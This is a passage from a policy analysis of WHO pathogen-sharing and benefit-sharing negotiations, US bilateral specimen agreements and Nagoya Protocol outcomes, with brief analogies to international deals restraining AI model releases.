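The EU fears that scientists and companies will bypass the system if its requirements are too demanding. They can already get sequences elsewhere. In *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), Alexandra Finch, who works on a campaign for a global public health convention, points out that scientists used several platforms to share sequences in recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks. Anyone can download sequences from GenBank without registering. GISAID requires registration, and Pathoplexus lets scientists choose between open release and a period of restricted use.

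Negotiators therefore have to weigh strict terms against participation. Suppose a strict contract secures 20% of each signatory's vaccine production but attracts companies that make only 40% of the world's supply. WHO would get 8% of world production. It would get the same 8% from a looser contract that secured only 10% but attracted companies making 80% of the supply. This part of the dispute is largely a disagreement about how many companies each design would attract, which nobody knows.

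The EU side is also concerned about speed. Fletcher (2023), in *Pathogen Sharing*, notes that the first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist posted the virus's sequence online. Separate, closed databases slow researchers who need to combine viral data with other data. Amber Scholz of the Leibniz Institute gave NPR the example of a scientist studying how a virus enters human cells, who has to analyse viral genes together with human proteins.

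The federated model also has a technical weakness. The results allowed to leave a node include "variant calls", which list where a genome differs from a known reference. Anyone with the reference and a complete list can reconstruct the new genome, and the genome of the COVID-19 virus has only about 30,000 letters. The node would have to withhold such results to keep the sequence from leaking. But a company needs the sequence of the relevant gene to design an mRNA vaccine, so it couldn't work from results that concealed it.

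A less rigid ban on downloads might avoid this. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan describe a system that blocks downloads unless the provider country permits them, while the Africa Group's own paper prohibits downloads by any route. If providers could grant permission, a manufacturer that had signed the contract could receive the sequence and start work. The Africa Group would have to give up its claim that no copy can circulate, but it could still require manufacturers to sign the contract first.

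### Why developing countries want contracts first

Developing countries point to what happened after they shared viruses and data during COVID-19. In July 2026 the Caribbean states told the working group that their low purchasing power had put them at the back of the queue for vaccines. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Guyana, speaking for several Caribbean countries, argued that benefits should not depend on negotiations held during a pandemic.

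Once a company has the data, it has less reason to sign a contract. Shashikant told NPR that if WHO had to chase a company for one five years later, the company could refuse. The orange route in the hybrid model is open to this objection. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan note that it sets no deadline for signing and no penalty for not signing, although a 2014 EU regulation sets a deadline in a similar arrangement for emergency pathogens.

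Anonymous access makes enforcement even harder. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* argues that a benefit-sharing system must at least be able to identify who used the data and for what. An anonymous download by a drug company looks the same as one by a university. Registration need not exclude researchers, and the managers of Pathoplexus reportedly told negotiators that it was compatible with their idea of open access. Requiring registration therefore seems a much smaller burden than forbidding downloads.

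The green route also creates a problem for countries that want to use the red one. If a virus has spread to three countries and two of them demand a contract first, a company can go to the third. This explains why African countries want countries to share pathogen information "exclusively" through WHO's system, as Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reports. The same article describes the pressure on their governments to sign separate deals with the United States.

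Exclusivity would commit countries to sharing through a system that might attract few companies. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) proposes that countries' obligations begin only once a minimum number of manufacturers are participating. This would protect countries from handing over viruses for nothing, but the system's start would then depend on companies that may prefer to wait.

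At the November meeting, Pakistan's delegate answered the argument that companies can find sequences anyway by distinguishing data that exist somewhere from access that is timely, lawful and traceable. That is a good reason for a company to prefer an official source, especially if it wants reliable information about where a virus came from, but a weaker reason to give away a tenth of its production when a public sequence would meet its needs.

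*As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Sassmannshausen and Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, objects to the whole "transactional approach". Zampetti also complained that the annex was holding the main agreement hostage. A week later Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to. Wealthy countries have already accepted the 20% target in Article 12, but they resist making use of the data conditional on a promise to meet it.

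### A proposal to move the obligation to the point of sale

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that works on access to medicines, proposes separating benefit-sharing from access to pathogens. Love argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that access to viruses and data gives weak leverage because companies have other sources, and that tracking every use may be impossible. He argues that governments have better leverage when a manufacturer asks permission to sell a pandemic product. They could then require proof of a supply contract with WHO, whatever data the company had used.

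This would meet much of the EU's concern about research and the developing countries' concern about anonymous users. Shashikant's objection about chasing companies would apply less, because a company without a contract could not sell. But the rule would need to apply in the large, rich markets where companies expect to earn most of their money. A regulator there would also be reluctant to keep a pandemic vaccine off the market over an unsigned contract. Governments would therefore have to get the contracts signed before the emergency, while companies still believed that a regulator might refuse to authorise their products.

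### How sequence data outgrew the treaties

The gap that Hampton described, between duties attached to physical material and companies that work from a file, opened as sequencing became cheap.

Bagley gives the example of Inmazeb, an Ebola treatment that US regulators approved in October 2020. Regeneron developed it partly from the genetic sequence of a virus taken from a survivor of the 2014 outbreak in Guinea. A German institute had uploaded the sequence to GenBank without restrictions, but it required anyone who received a physical sample to sign an agreement acknowledging the need to negotiate benefit-sharing with Guinea for commercial products. Regeneron appears to have used only the sequence, and it owed Guinea no money or discounted doses.

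The US government had committed more than $400 million to the drug's development and contracted to buy all the company could produce. It then offered free doses to the Democratic Republic of the Congo when Ebola returned there. African patients could therefore receive the drug because the US chose to donate it, but they had no right to it.

A wider definition of genetic resources alone would not have changed this. As Bagley points out, the United States belongs to neither the convention nor the Nagoya Protocol, and Guinea had no national law for a user to comply with.

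Sequence data can replace the virus itself. In 2017 a Canadian team built horsepox virus from a published sequence. The team could have requested a sample from a US government laboratory, but would have had to accept terms on any commercial products. Bagley cites researchers who thought the team had chosen synthesis to avoid those terms.

The biodiversity convention's members formally took up sequence data in 2016 but did not agree on the Cali Fund, which companies that use such data are meant to pay into, until 2024. Meanwhile, countries changed their own laws, taking at least five different approaches, according to a study for the convention's secretariat.

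Negotiators keep widening the scope of the rules as they try to catch up. In July 2026 the Africa Group asked for the annex to address synthetic products and compounds developed from shared sequences. If the annex covered only samples and sequences, companies could again avoid the rules by shifting their work to products designed from them. The group's federated model is also meant to prevent automated systems from copying sequence data in bulk.

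### How much the delays prove

These dates are weak evidence that benefit-sharing deals are inherently slow, because the cases are few and not independent. Several possible causes of delay also occur together in the annex talks, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed.

The number of countries involved may have slowed the negotiations. WHO has more than 190 member states, and they usually negotiate by consensus. Its constitution allows the assembly to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the 80 or so states that support the draft contracts are too few to win one. Even a successful vote would be of limited use if it alienated the countries where the vaccine makers are.

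The PIP talks are evidence against the number of countries being the main cause of delay. They involved about as many countries, in the same organisation and with the same habit of consensus, yet they produced a complete framework with model contracts in four years. The negotiators had a narrower task, because they dealt with one kind of virus, an existing laboratory network and an identifiable group of manufacturers, and did not need a treaty that countries would have to ratify. They also left sequence data largely unresolved, which probably explains much of the difference in speed, since sequence data are at the centre of the dispute between the federated and hybrid models.

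The Pandemic Agreement followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Its 2025 adoption date understates how long the process takes because it leaves out the annex. A fair comparison would measure the time until someone owes a benefit under working rules. By that measure, the PIP Framework took about five years from its mandate, and the Pandemic Agreement will take at least five and a half, even if everything goes to plan.

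Long talks also cause further delay because experienced people leave. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Amprou warns that when a process drags on, the diplomats and health experts who were there at the beginning leave. Cullinan (2026), in *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*, reports that one co-chair and two vice-chairs left after the July meeting. One of them, Madeleine Heywood of Australia, had a child who was six months old when the talks started and five and a half years old when she stepped back.

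Small delegations are less able to absorb such losses. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls that African countries might send one or two negotiators where others sent 20 to 25. They coped by working as a bloc, which gave them influence. But a bloc of 47 countries has to consult its capitals before it can change position, as the Africa Group was doing in July over its federated model.

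The effect of the American absence is less clear. The United States left WHO and has taken no part in the annex talks. This removed a powerful country that might have opposed binding contracts, but also a large vaccine market and the home government of many manufacturers. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, told NPR that Washington's bilateral deals could undermine the WHO system. Each deal gives a provider country something in return for its pathogens and leaves a common system with less to offer companies later.

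Urgency has not been enough to produce an agreement either. The DRC was fighting a fast-growing Ebola outbreak during the September talks, but several delegations told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. Their caution makes sense if a bad annex would bind them for decades. But it means an emergency can make the terms more important to each side without making them easier to agree on.

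### Which delays would recur in an AI deal

An access-for-restraint deal among the few states able to build frontier models would avoid the delays caused by having many parties. It would not need 60 ratifications, and no party would be likely to send one negotiator to face 25. The parties might also avoid much of the argument over where the data are kept, because the federated model resembles the way most leading AI companies already sell access to their models.

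The dispute over who commits first would probably recur in AI negotiations. A developer would want guaranteed access before giving up an open release, while the provider would want proof of restraint before supplying its best models. Scope would also be a problem, because a limit written for today's largest training runs might miss a dangerous model built more cheaply. Each refusal would matter more because there would be only a few parties. The annex talks could continue without the United States, but an AI deal would probably fail if a state able to publish a frontier model stayed out.

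The PIP talks took four years, and even that pace would be slow for a deal on AI access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open models less than a year behind closed ones. A small group would have to negotiate several times faster than WHO's members did on influenza, or agree to halt releases temporarily while it worked out the rest of the deal.

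## States that withheld samples or made separate deals

While WHO's members negotiated common rules, some countries acted on their own. Indonesia withheld bird flu samples to get better terms. South Africa promptly reported a new COVID-19 variant and lost many of its air links. Since December 2025, at least eleven governments have promised samples directly to the United States in contracts tied to health aid. These cases suggest that a country's legal right to withhold samples matters less than what each side would lose if it did.

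### Indonesia's refusal in 2006

In December 2006 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's network of influenza laboratories. It was then the country most affected by the virus, which epidemiologists thought could cause the next pandemic, according to *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026), a report by Public Citizen, a US group that campaigns for access to medicines. Indonesia recorded 42 human cases in 2007, 37 of them fatal.

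Indonesia's health ministry had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, which the company had obtained through WHO's network without Indonesia's consent. The government wanted an assured supply of affordable vaccine and a say in which companies received its viruses. The dispute became public in early 2007. At about the same time, while protesting against the common system, Indonesia signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter to trade samples for help with vaccine production.

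Many developing countries supported the complaint. After a meeting with WHO in Jakarta in March 2007, Indonesia said it would resume sharing but sent few samples in the following years. American officials and many influenza scientists objected strongly. Without recent samples, laboratories could not tell whether the virus was adapting to people or becoming resistant to drugs, and vaccine developers could not check whether their candidate strains still matched it.

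Indonesia's withholding of samples can be read as a justified protest. The country had shared viruses under informal rules, and WHO's members began negotiating better ones only after it stopped. The talks they authorised in May 2007 produced the PIP Framework, whose contracts with manufacturers respond fairly directly to Indonesia's demand for vaccines.

The other reading is that Indonesia used a danger to everyone as a bargaining chip. Its leverage came from making a pandemic strain harder to detect, and Indonesians living near infected poultry were among the people most exposed. H5N1 did not start spreading easily between people in those years, so the tactic never did the full harm it could have. But even a small added risk would have been serious. If the missing samples added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll was 1,000 deaths, more than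 all the human deaths ever recorded from H5N1.

The two readings are compatible, since a tactic can be both effective and reckless. The refusal clearly put the issue on WHO's agenda, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the result. The 2009 influenza pandemic, caused by a different virus, began halfway through the talks and gave developing countries a new reason to demand vaccine commitments.

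Indonesia had leverage because it held the strains that laboratories most needed. But it won a common system that distributes vaccines by need, so it gained no larger share than countries that had never withheld samples. A government considering the same tactic would face most of the criticism itself for gains that all countries would share.

### The travel bans after Omicron

South Africa, by contrast, suffered for sharing quickly. On 24 November 2021 it reported a heavily mutated COVID-19 variant that scientists in South Africa and Botswana had identified. WHO named it Omicron two days later. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others restricted travel from southern Africa. IR Insider's *Recent U.S.-African Health Agreements Face Backlash* describes the bans as harsh and damaging to South Africa's economy.

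South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the travel bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in sequencing. Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the variant had already reached Europe. The bans applied to the countries that had looked for it, even though it was spreading elsewhere too.

The governments that imposed the travel restrictions knew little about the variant and were trying to gain time, not to penalise disclosure. But a health ministry deciding whether to report the next variant will care more about the consequences than the motive. Silence might have kept flights running for another week or two, while harming the rest of the world.

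This is good evidence that sharing early can harm a country, but weaker evidence that the harm deters countries from sharing. South African scientists continued to report new variants in 2022. A less open government might have decided to share less, but it probably would not have said so publicly.

The case also shows how little leverage a country has after it has shared a sequence. South Africa could not take the sequence back when the flights stopped. The benefits that WHO's members are negotiating in the PABS annex, such as vaccines and tests, would not replace lost tourism income. A country with a large travel industry might therefore lose more by reporting an outbreak than it could expect to receive in return.

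### The American template

The United States began offering its own terms in late 2025, after it had left WHO, dismantled its foreign aid agency USAID, and frozen or cut many health programmes. Under its America First Global Health Strategy, it now negotiates a multi-year aid agreement with each country and asks many of them to sign a separate specimen sharing agreement.

The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) has the heading "Not for public disclosure", but it leaked. Bass, in *First look*, reproduced the full text in November 2025. Its main terms are:

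- **Deadline.** The country must begin sharing samples and related data within five days of a US request, unless the two governments agree on another timeline.
- **Onward transfer.** The US government may pass the material to as many as ten American companies or institutions that can help to develop tests or countermeasures.
- **Benefits.** If a countermeasure is "developed primarily" from the country's material, the US will prioritise the country's request immediately after American domestic need.
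- **Duration.** The agreement lasts 25 years.
- **Penalty.** If the country fails to share, the US may change or end its health aid.

The deadline in the model agreement is looser than the one in an earlier template for the main aid agreements. Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* reported that the template set the deadline at five days from detection, whether or not the US had asked. Countries were also expected to notify the US within one day of detecting an outbreak, so American officials would usually know when to make a request.

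The benefits clause commits the US to very little. It sets no number of doses, and the US accepts it only "subject to the availability of funds". If a manufacturer made 100 million doses of vaccine a month and the US wanted two for each of its roughly 340 million residents, the US could take the whole output for almost seven months before the other country's priority had any effect. Under Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, a participating manufacturer of the same size would have to donate at least 10 million doses to WHO in each of those months, if its contract required monthly delivery.

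The US could also use the word "primarily" to avoid its commitment. Bass points out that developers often combine sequences from several countries, so the US could argue that no single country's material was the main source. The price clause commits the US only to "best efforts" to supply the product at or below the price the US government pays, which may still be very high. Bass gives the example of lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug that costs $28,000 per person per year in the US and $55 in low-income countries.

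Either side may leave the specimen agreement with one year's notice once the aid agreement has ended, so a country that received no further aid after 2030 could be out by the end of 2031. Critics have concentrated on the mismatch between 25 years of sharing and aid that runs only from 2026 to 2030, but this exit makes the mismatch less severe than it looks. In practice, the specimen agreement binds a country for as long as it wants American health aid. The US may keep using any samples it has already received.

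The template doesn't forbid countries from joining a WHO system, but it requires that their membership "shall not prejudice" their obligations to the US. If the two systems conflicted, the country would have to put its obligations to the US first or risk losing its aid. It could not take a dispute to a court or an arbitrator, because the agreement provides only for consultations between the two governments. By contrast, a company that breaks an SMTA2 can face binding arbitration.

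The aid is less certain than the duty to share samples. South Centre notes that the template for the main aid agreement explicitly does not legally bind the United States, which can suspend or end the funding at its discretion. A country could lose the money through no fault of its own and still have to share samples for another year.

### What the signed agreements changed

Public Citizen compared seven signed specimen agreements with the template. Six came from the State Department's website and the group obtained the seventh independently. Its reviewers recorded where each country had changed the wording, with these results:

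- Three of the seven countries (Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda) changed the benefits section.
- The same three won a right to know when the US passes on a sample, and their agreements dropped the limit of ten recipients.
- Two (Nigeria and Uganda) secured a promise that the US would acknowledge their contribution in publications.

Public Citizen concludes that the agreements keep most of the template's language and differ from the Africa Group's proposal in nearly every important respect. The group is not neutral, since it favours stronger benefit-sharing and is suing the State Department for records of the health deals. Readers can check its counts against the published texts, but it compares contracts that countries could sign with a proposal that WHO's members have not adopted. A health minister who rejected the American terms in December 2025 would have had no agreement.

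The terms also changed more in negotiation than those counts suggest. The U.S. State Department's *Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) with Lesotho has almost the same wording as the template, but it lasts five years instead of 25. Newsday (2026) reported that the draft for this small country had set the full 25 years. None of the six agreements below has a first term longer than ten years.

| | Deadline after a US request | Initial term | Onward transfer to US entities | Benefits compared with the template |
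|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 5 days | 25 years | Up to 10 | Priority after US domestic need |
| Lesotho | 5 days | 5 years | Up to 10 | Same |
| Eswatini | 7 days | 10 years | Up to 10 | Nearly the same |
| Cameroon | 5 days | 10 years | Up to 10 | Same |
| Malawi | 7 days | 7 years | Up to 10, with notice | Same, plus acknowledgement and talks on wider benefits |
| Mozambique | 8 working days, with national approval | 5 years | No limit, with notice | Same, plus the option of buying products with aid money |
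| Nigeria | 5 days | 5 years, renewable for 5 | No limit, with notice | "Priority access", donations, acknowledgement and shared findings |

Nigeria got the best benefits clause of the six. In the US State Department's text, the US promises to "facilitate" priority access and donations, and the text doesn't explicitly place Nigeria behind American domestic need. But the US may pay for the donations by diverting money from Nigeria's health aid. Nigeria could then receive a vaccine but lose malaria or HIV funding of the same value.

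Mozambique won more control over what leaves the country. Its agreement with the U.S. State Department requires a national authority for ethics, biosafety and security to approve each transfer, though the authority may not withhold approval unreasonably. *Malawi, US finalise specimen deal, allay fears* (Mwale, 2026) reports that Malawi's health ministry has tried to reassure the public by stating that no data will leave without authorisation. However, Malawi has already agreed in the signed text to authorise transfers to up to ten American recipients, although the State Department must notify it of each one.

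Cameroon accepted a condition harsher than anything in the template. If both governments agree that a sample is too small to share with the US, Cameroon must not share it with any other country or outside body, so a WHO laboratory could not receive it either. The U.S. State Department's text gives the example of a patient who dies and is buried before doctors can collect enough material. If Cameroon later obtains more material, it must inform the US and, if asked, share the material within 48 hours of its becoming available.

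Countries won shorter contracts, a few more days, and notice or credit, all of which required little of the US. None of the six agreements guarantees any doses. Countries may have had to give something up even for the right to notice, because Nigeria, Mozambique and Uganda can find out where their samples go but no longer have a limit on the number of recipients.

U.S. State Department negotiators gave Eswatini, with about a million people, a longer deadline than Nigeria, with more than 200 million, so population alone doesn't explain the terms. In a separate review of nine of the main aid agreements, Public Citizen found large differences that often had no clear connection with disease levels or health budgets. Secrecy may be part of the explanation, because a government that can't see what its neighbours obtained doesn't know what to ask for. Human Rights Watch's *2025-2026 US Bilateral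 Health Agreements* reports that the State Department posted five of the aid agreements in March 2026 and removed them days later.

### The American case for the agreements

The US government presents specimen sharing as a reasonable condition for a large amount of aid. In August 2026 its embassy in Harare called sharing samples in outbreaks a "long-standing global practice", according to allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026). The embassy denied that the US wanted Zimbabweans' personal data. It also rejected the claim that Zimbabweans would not benefit from the research, saying they had received American treatments and vaccines for decades.

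Officials have been open about the national interest involved. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has spoken of wanting to "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores" (Health Policy Watch) and has said that aid should directly benefit the American people (ProPublica). The US also has reason to arrange its own supply of samples because it has left WHO.

There is a good public health argument for part of the US deals. A five-day deadline is useful in an outbreak, and American companies and laboratories are among the most likely to produce a test or vaccine quickly. The US also agreed to pay for some laboratory staff and supplies, at least at first. Its contracts were in force by January 2026, while the WHO system still has no working rules.

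The embassy's appeal to past practice is less convincing. Countries used to send influenza viruses to a common network, but under the new contracts they send samples to one government, which can cut off HIV funding if the samples don't arrive. South Centre notes that states currently have no international obligation to give specimens or sequence data to another country. The US has been generous in the past, but the decision to help was its own, as when it offered free Ebola treatment to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

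### Countries that refused

On 4 December 2025, Kenya became the first country to sign an aid agreement, under which the US would provide up to $1.6 billion over five years. *US-Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead* (Cullinan, 2025) quotes an American official who called it a model for dozens of others. But Kenya did not sign a specimen agreement. According to Public Citizen, a health ministry official said the two countries would test outbreak samples jointly instead. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reported this within days of the signing.

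Kenya may only have postponed the question of specimen sharing. JURIST's *HRW*, a summary of Human Rights Watch's assessment of seven aid agreements, reports that all seven, including Kenya's, contain a commitment to negotiate it. Munga and Rosero report that Kenyan courts halted Kenya's agreement after a petition over privacy and transparency, but the framework had approval by July 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya, U.S. Sign Major Pact to Boost Disease Surveillance* (2026).

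Tanzania's health minister also said the country did not enter a specimen agreement, according to Public Citizen. Tanzania signed its aid agreement on 1 July 2026. Both countries therefore declined the specimen contract and still reached a deal on aid.

Zimbabwe turned down the whole package, which the US embassy valued at $365 million over five years. *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the demands for data and specimens were part of the reason. Nick Mangwana, a government spokesman, objected that Zimbabwe would provide the raw materials for science with no assurance of access to the products. Indonesia had made nearly the same complaint twenty years earlier.

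In response, the US ambassador, Pamela Tremont, announced that American-supported health programmes would finish at the end of September 2026, according to The Zimbabwean's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026). The offer Zimbabwe rejected averaged $73 million a year. Tremont credited past American support with helping Zimbabwe get more than 95% of people with HIV onto treatment, and the government now has to maintain that level without that help.

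Zambia held out and got better terms. It rejected an early version of the deal, and its foreign minister objected to linking health aid to American access to critical minerals. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) quotes a leaked State Department memo on the need to show willingness to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". In October 2026 Zambia nevertheless signed an agreement that its health minister said had no specimen-sharing conditions. The minister said the US would contribute $1.5 billion over five years.

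Ghana also rejected the terms and will miss out on the funding, according to allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal As Zimbabwe Rejects Terms* (2026). Local media reported that Namibia had refused some of the clauses, and the US later announced that it would phase out HIV funding there, but neither government publicly connected the two events.

Some countries could therefore refuse the specimen contract, but refusing the whole aid agreement was expensive. The US may have wanted Kenya as its first signatory and Zambia for its minerals, which would have made both harder to abandon. This is plausible, but the public record doesn't establish it. Zimbabwe could refuse on grounds of sovereignty, as Indonesia had. But Indonesia was withholding samples that laboratories needed at the time, while Zimbabwe was refusing to promise samples from future outbreaks and still had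 HIV clinics to fund.

The US had also left these countries worse off without a deal by cutting their funding. Human Rights Watch puts the 2025 cuts at more than $800 million across seven countries that later signed. A government that had just lost its funding was in a poor position to bargain over the conditions for restoring it, and a few days' notice before a transfer to an American company must have seemed minor compared with the supply of HIV drugs.

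### How far the separate deals have weakened the common one

The South Centre warned in December 2025 that African countries might lose their leverage in the WHO talks if several of them signed deals with the US. Michel Kazatchkine, a member of an independent panel on pandemic preparedness, told negotiators that the deals would bypass WHO, according to Devex's *US template for bilateral health deals bypasses WHO pandemic negotiations*. Many governments were negotiating at WHO and with the US at the same time. Zimbabwe was one of them, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements*.

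The Africa Group wants manufacturers to sign contracts before they get samples, but a company that the US government selects can get a sample without signing. If enough countries supply the US directly, the companies with the most to offer have less reason to sign.

Public Citizen suggests the countries could limit the damage by always sharing sequences through common databases. The template makes this difficult, because a country may use a public database instead of transferring sequences directly only if the US requests it. An open database would also not meet the Africa Group's demand for contracts.

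So far the African bloc has held together. More than 80% of its members reportedly endorsed the federated model in July 2026, seven months after the first bilateral contracts. The WHO talks are late, but they were already stuck on disputes between African and European governments. The American deals may have made the common system less valuable without causing its delay. Negotiators were meeting again in Geneva in the first week of December 2026, according to *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026).

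These cases show that withholding samples can start a negotiation, that early disclosure can bring a penalty, and that a rich government can obtain samples outside a common system, but they don't show how often any of this happens. Indonesia is famous because it protested loudly and a framework followed, whereas a country that quietly delayed a shipment and gained nothing would probably leave no record.

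The American evidence has similar gaps. Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements* lists 36 aid agreements up to October 2026, and State Department disclosures show that at least eleven countries signed specimen agreements. Researchers don't know how many other countries were asked, how many refused, or what they gave up as a result. The few countries whose ministers spoke to the press are not a sound basis for calculating a refusal rate.

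### Separate deals over model releases

The American contracts suggest that in AI, too, a rich buyer can undercut a common bargain by dealing with sellers one at a time. This could help or hurt a limit on open release, depending on what the buyer wants.

A government that wants a virus sample usually needs only one country to supply it, so once one country sells, the others have little to offer. Paying AI developers for restraint is different because the government needs an agreement with every developer able to release a dangerous model. Suppose there are five such developers, and a limit on releases that covers all of them is worth $10 billion to the government. It signs contracts with four of them for $500 million each. The fifth can then ask for almost $10 billion, because its release would make the other four contracts nearly worthless.

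Separate deals could still help if there are few capable developers and the buyer is paying for restraint. They are quick to sign. The United States signed 15 aid agreements in the six weeks from 4 December 2025, while the WHO talks made little progress. The buyer can also offer each developer what it most wants, such as computing power for one and customers for another. Each contract could take effect only when all five developers have signed, so that the buyer doesn't pay for four contracts that are useless without the fifth.

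Separate deals would weaken a common agreement on restraint if the state offering AI access wanted something else in return. A leading AI state might offer a country cheap access to its best models in exchange for minerals or military cooperation, without asking it to limit releases. The country would then have less reason to join the common agreement, because it would already have the access offered there as a reward for restraint. A few such deals with countries that can build strong models could be enough to defeat the agreement.

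Different expiry dates would also be a problem. The specimen agreements with Lesotho, Malawi and Cameroon last five, seven and ten years, and the US can keep using Lesotho's samples after its agreement ends. If three AI developers promised restraint for the same periods, all three would be bound for only five years. The first could then publish its weights while the buyer was still providing what it had promised the other two.

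## What benefit-sharing has delivered in money and products

Manufacturers have paid WHO about $350 million under the PIP Framework since 2012. The Nagoya Protocol covers far more than influenza viruses, yet governments report receiving about $54 million through it, most of it paid to India. The Cali Fund, which asks companies to pay for using sequence data, had received $7,085 by October 2026.

Companies have also promised vaccines, medicines and test kits under the influenza framework. None has had to deliver them yet, because there has been no influenza pandemic since governments adopted the framework in 2011.

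### Many laws and little money under the Nagoya Protocol

The fullest record is *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). It draws mainly on national reports, which 96 of the 142 parties had submitted by 9 March 2026, and on other official records for the rest.

| Number of parties | February 2018 | March 2026 |
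|---|---|---|
| In the protocol | 105 | 142 |
| With laws, rules or policies on access and benefit-sharing | 75 | 110 |
| With an authority that can grant access | 57 | 105 |
| With a checkpoint for users | 29 | 65 |
| That have published a certificate of lawful access | 12 | 34 |

Enforcement lags behind legislation. Fewer than half of the parties have a checkpoint, the office that is supposed to ask users where their material came from. Governments told the secretariat that environment ministries find it hard to give this job to offices they don't control. Of the 110 parties with laws, rules or policies, 44 said they needed more to carry out the protocol fully. According to the review's official conclusions, reprinted by IIFB (2026), a forum of indigenous peoples' organisations, the counts do not show whether the new laws and offices work.

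Of the 74 parties that require consent for access, 28 reported receiving money. Only 23 parties gave amounts, which came to about $53 million since the protocol took effect in 2014. India received $34.6 million, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million. Ten of the 23 received less than $100,000 each.

Most countries have yet to receive a share of commercial profits. Twenty-two parties reported access fees or other up-front payments, while 12 reported milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. The secretariat points out that a product may take decades to reach the market, so some contracts may still bring in money. One Ethiopian agreement combined $50,000 up front with a licence fee of $2,000 a year and a royalty of 3.5% of any net profits. The up-front payment equalled 25 years of licence fees.

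In their own count from 103 national reports, Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, found 65 countries with access and benefit-sharing laws, of which 22 reported receiving money. Those 22 received about $54 million in total over an average of eight and a half years, or a little over $6 million a year. That is about $280,000 a year per country, but India raises the average a great deal. The other 21 averaged roughly $100,000 a year each.

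The two totals agree closely, as do the two figures for India (Covington's is $35.1 million). But both counts rely on governments' own reports, so their agreement is better evidence that the reports were added up correctly than that the money was paid. The counts of countries with laws are further apart, at 65 and 110, probably because the secretariat included policies and administrative measures and also looked at countries that had filed no report.

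The true total could well be higher. Many governments told the secretariat that they have no system for tracking benefits. South Korea keeps its figures confidential to protect trade secrets, and South Africa's total leaves out money that companies paid directly to harvesters. A smaller error goes the other way, because Covington's total includes $2 million that Brazil received over about 25 years, some of which may predate the protocol. Governments also interpreted the questions differently, and the secretariat's $53 million is the midpoint between its lowest and highest readings of their answers.

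Benefits other than money are more common but harder to count, because they have no common unit. Fifty-nine parties reported some, most often research results, followed by scientific collaboration and training. France listed 370 actions. In Ethiopia, a project to sell products from East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity that pumps water to a village. Some of the collaborations would presumably have happened without the protocol.

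These figures are also a poor measure of what a virus sample is worth. Neither total separates pathogens from other genetic resources, and most of the products that governments described to the secretariat come from plants. Indonesia, which once withheld its bird flu viruses, reported about $2.4 million over seven years for all its genetic resources. The record is better evidence about case-by-case contracts, which have brought most countries no benefits they could quantify.

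### What the access laws cost companies and researchers

Van Vooren and Gevrenova estimate that a large company typically spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year on complying with access laws. A few spend more than $10 million. If seven companies spent $1 million each, their total would exceed what all the reporting countries together receive in a year.

The estimate comes from the authors' experience with clients, with no sample size or named company. Covington advises the industries that pay under these laws. Van Vooren represents industry on the Cali Fund's steering committee and was the drug industry's lead lawyer on the WHO Pandemic Agreement. The law firm also earns fees from complicated rules, so its interests are mixed. The exact amounts deserve little weight, but compliance is unlikely to be cheap. A company that works with material from 30 countries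 has to comply with as many as 30 sets of rules and be able to trace each sample for years.

Governments have costs too. Van Vooren and Gevrenova found that Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on administration between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of all the money Brazil reported. That figure leaves out the cost of writing the laws, reviewing applications and enforcing the rules.

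Researchers may lose more time than money. The official conclusions that IIFB reprinted describe differing national procedures as a key challenge for users, who have to work out what each law covers, how to get a permit and how to negotiate a contract. But the conclusions don't measure how many months users lose or how many projects they abandon.

Delays become more likely when a study needs samples from several countries. Suppose a laboratory wants to compare samples of a virus from ten countries, and each application independently has a 10% chance of being delayed for a year. The chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The laboratory can then wait or leave a country out, but the omission may matter a lot if that country has the newest strain.

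Access laws can also affect work on seasonal influenza. The PIP Framework does not cover seasonal viruses, so a country may apply its ordinary permit rules to them. WHO recommends strains for seasonal vaccines twice a year, so a sample delayed for six months could miss a selection.

Under the protocol, governments must take emergencies into account, but many have not reported doing so. The secretariat counted 81 parties that had paid due regard to health emergencies. Only 42 parties, or 30%, had considered the need for fast access and benefit-sharing, which would matter most to a laboratory in the first weeks of an outbreak.

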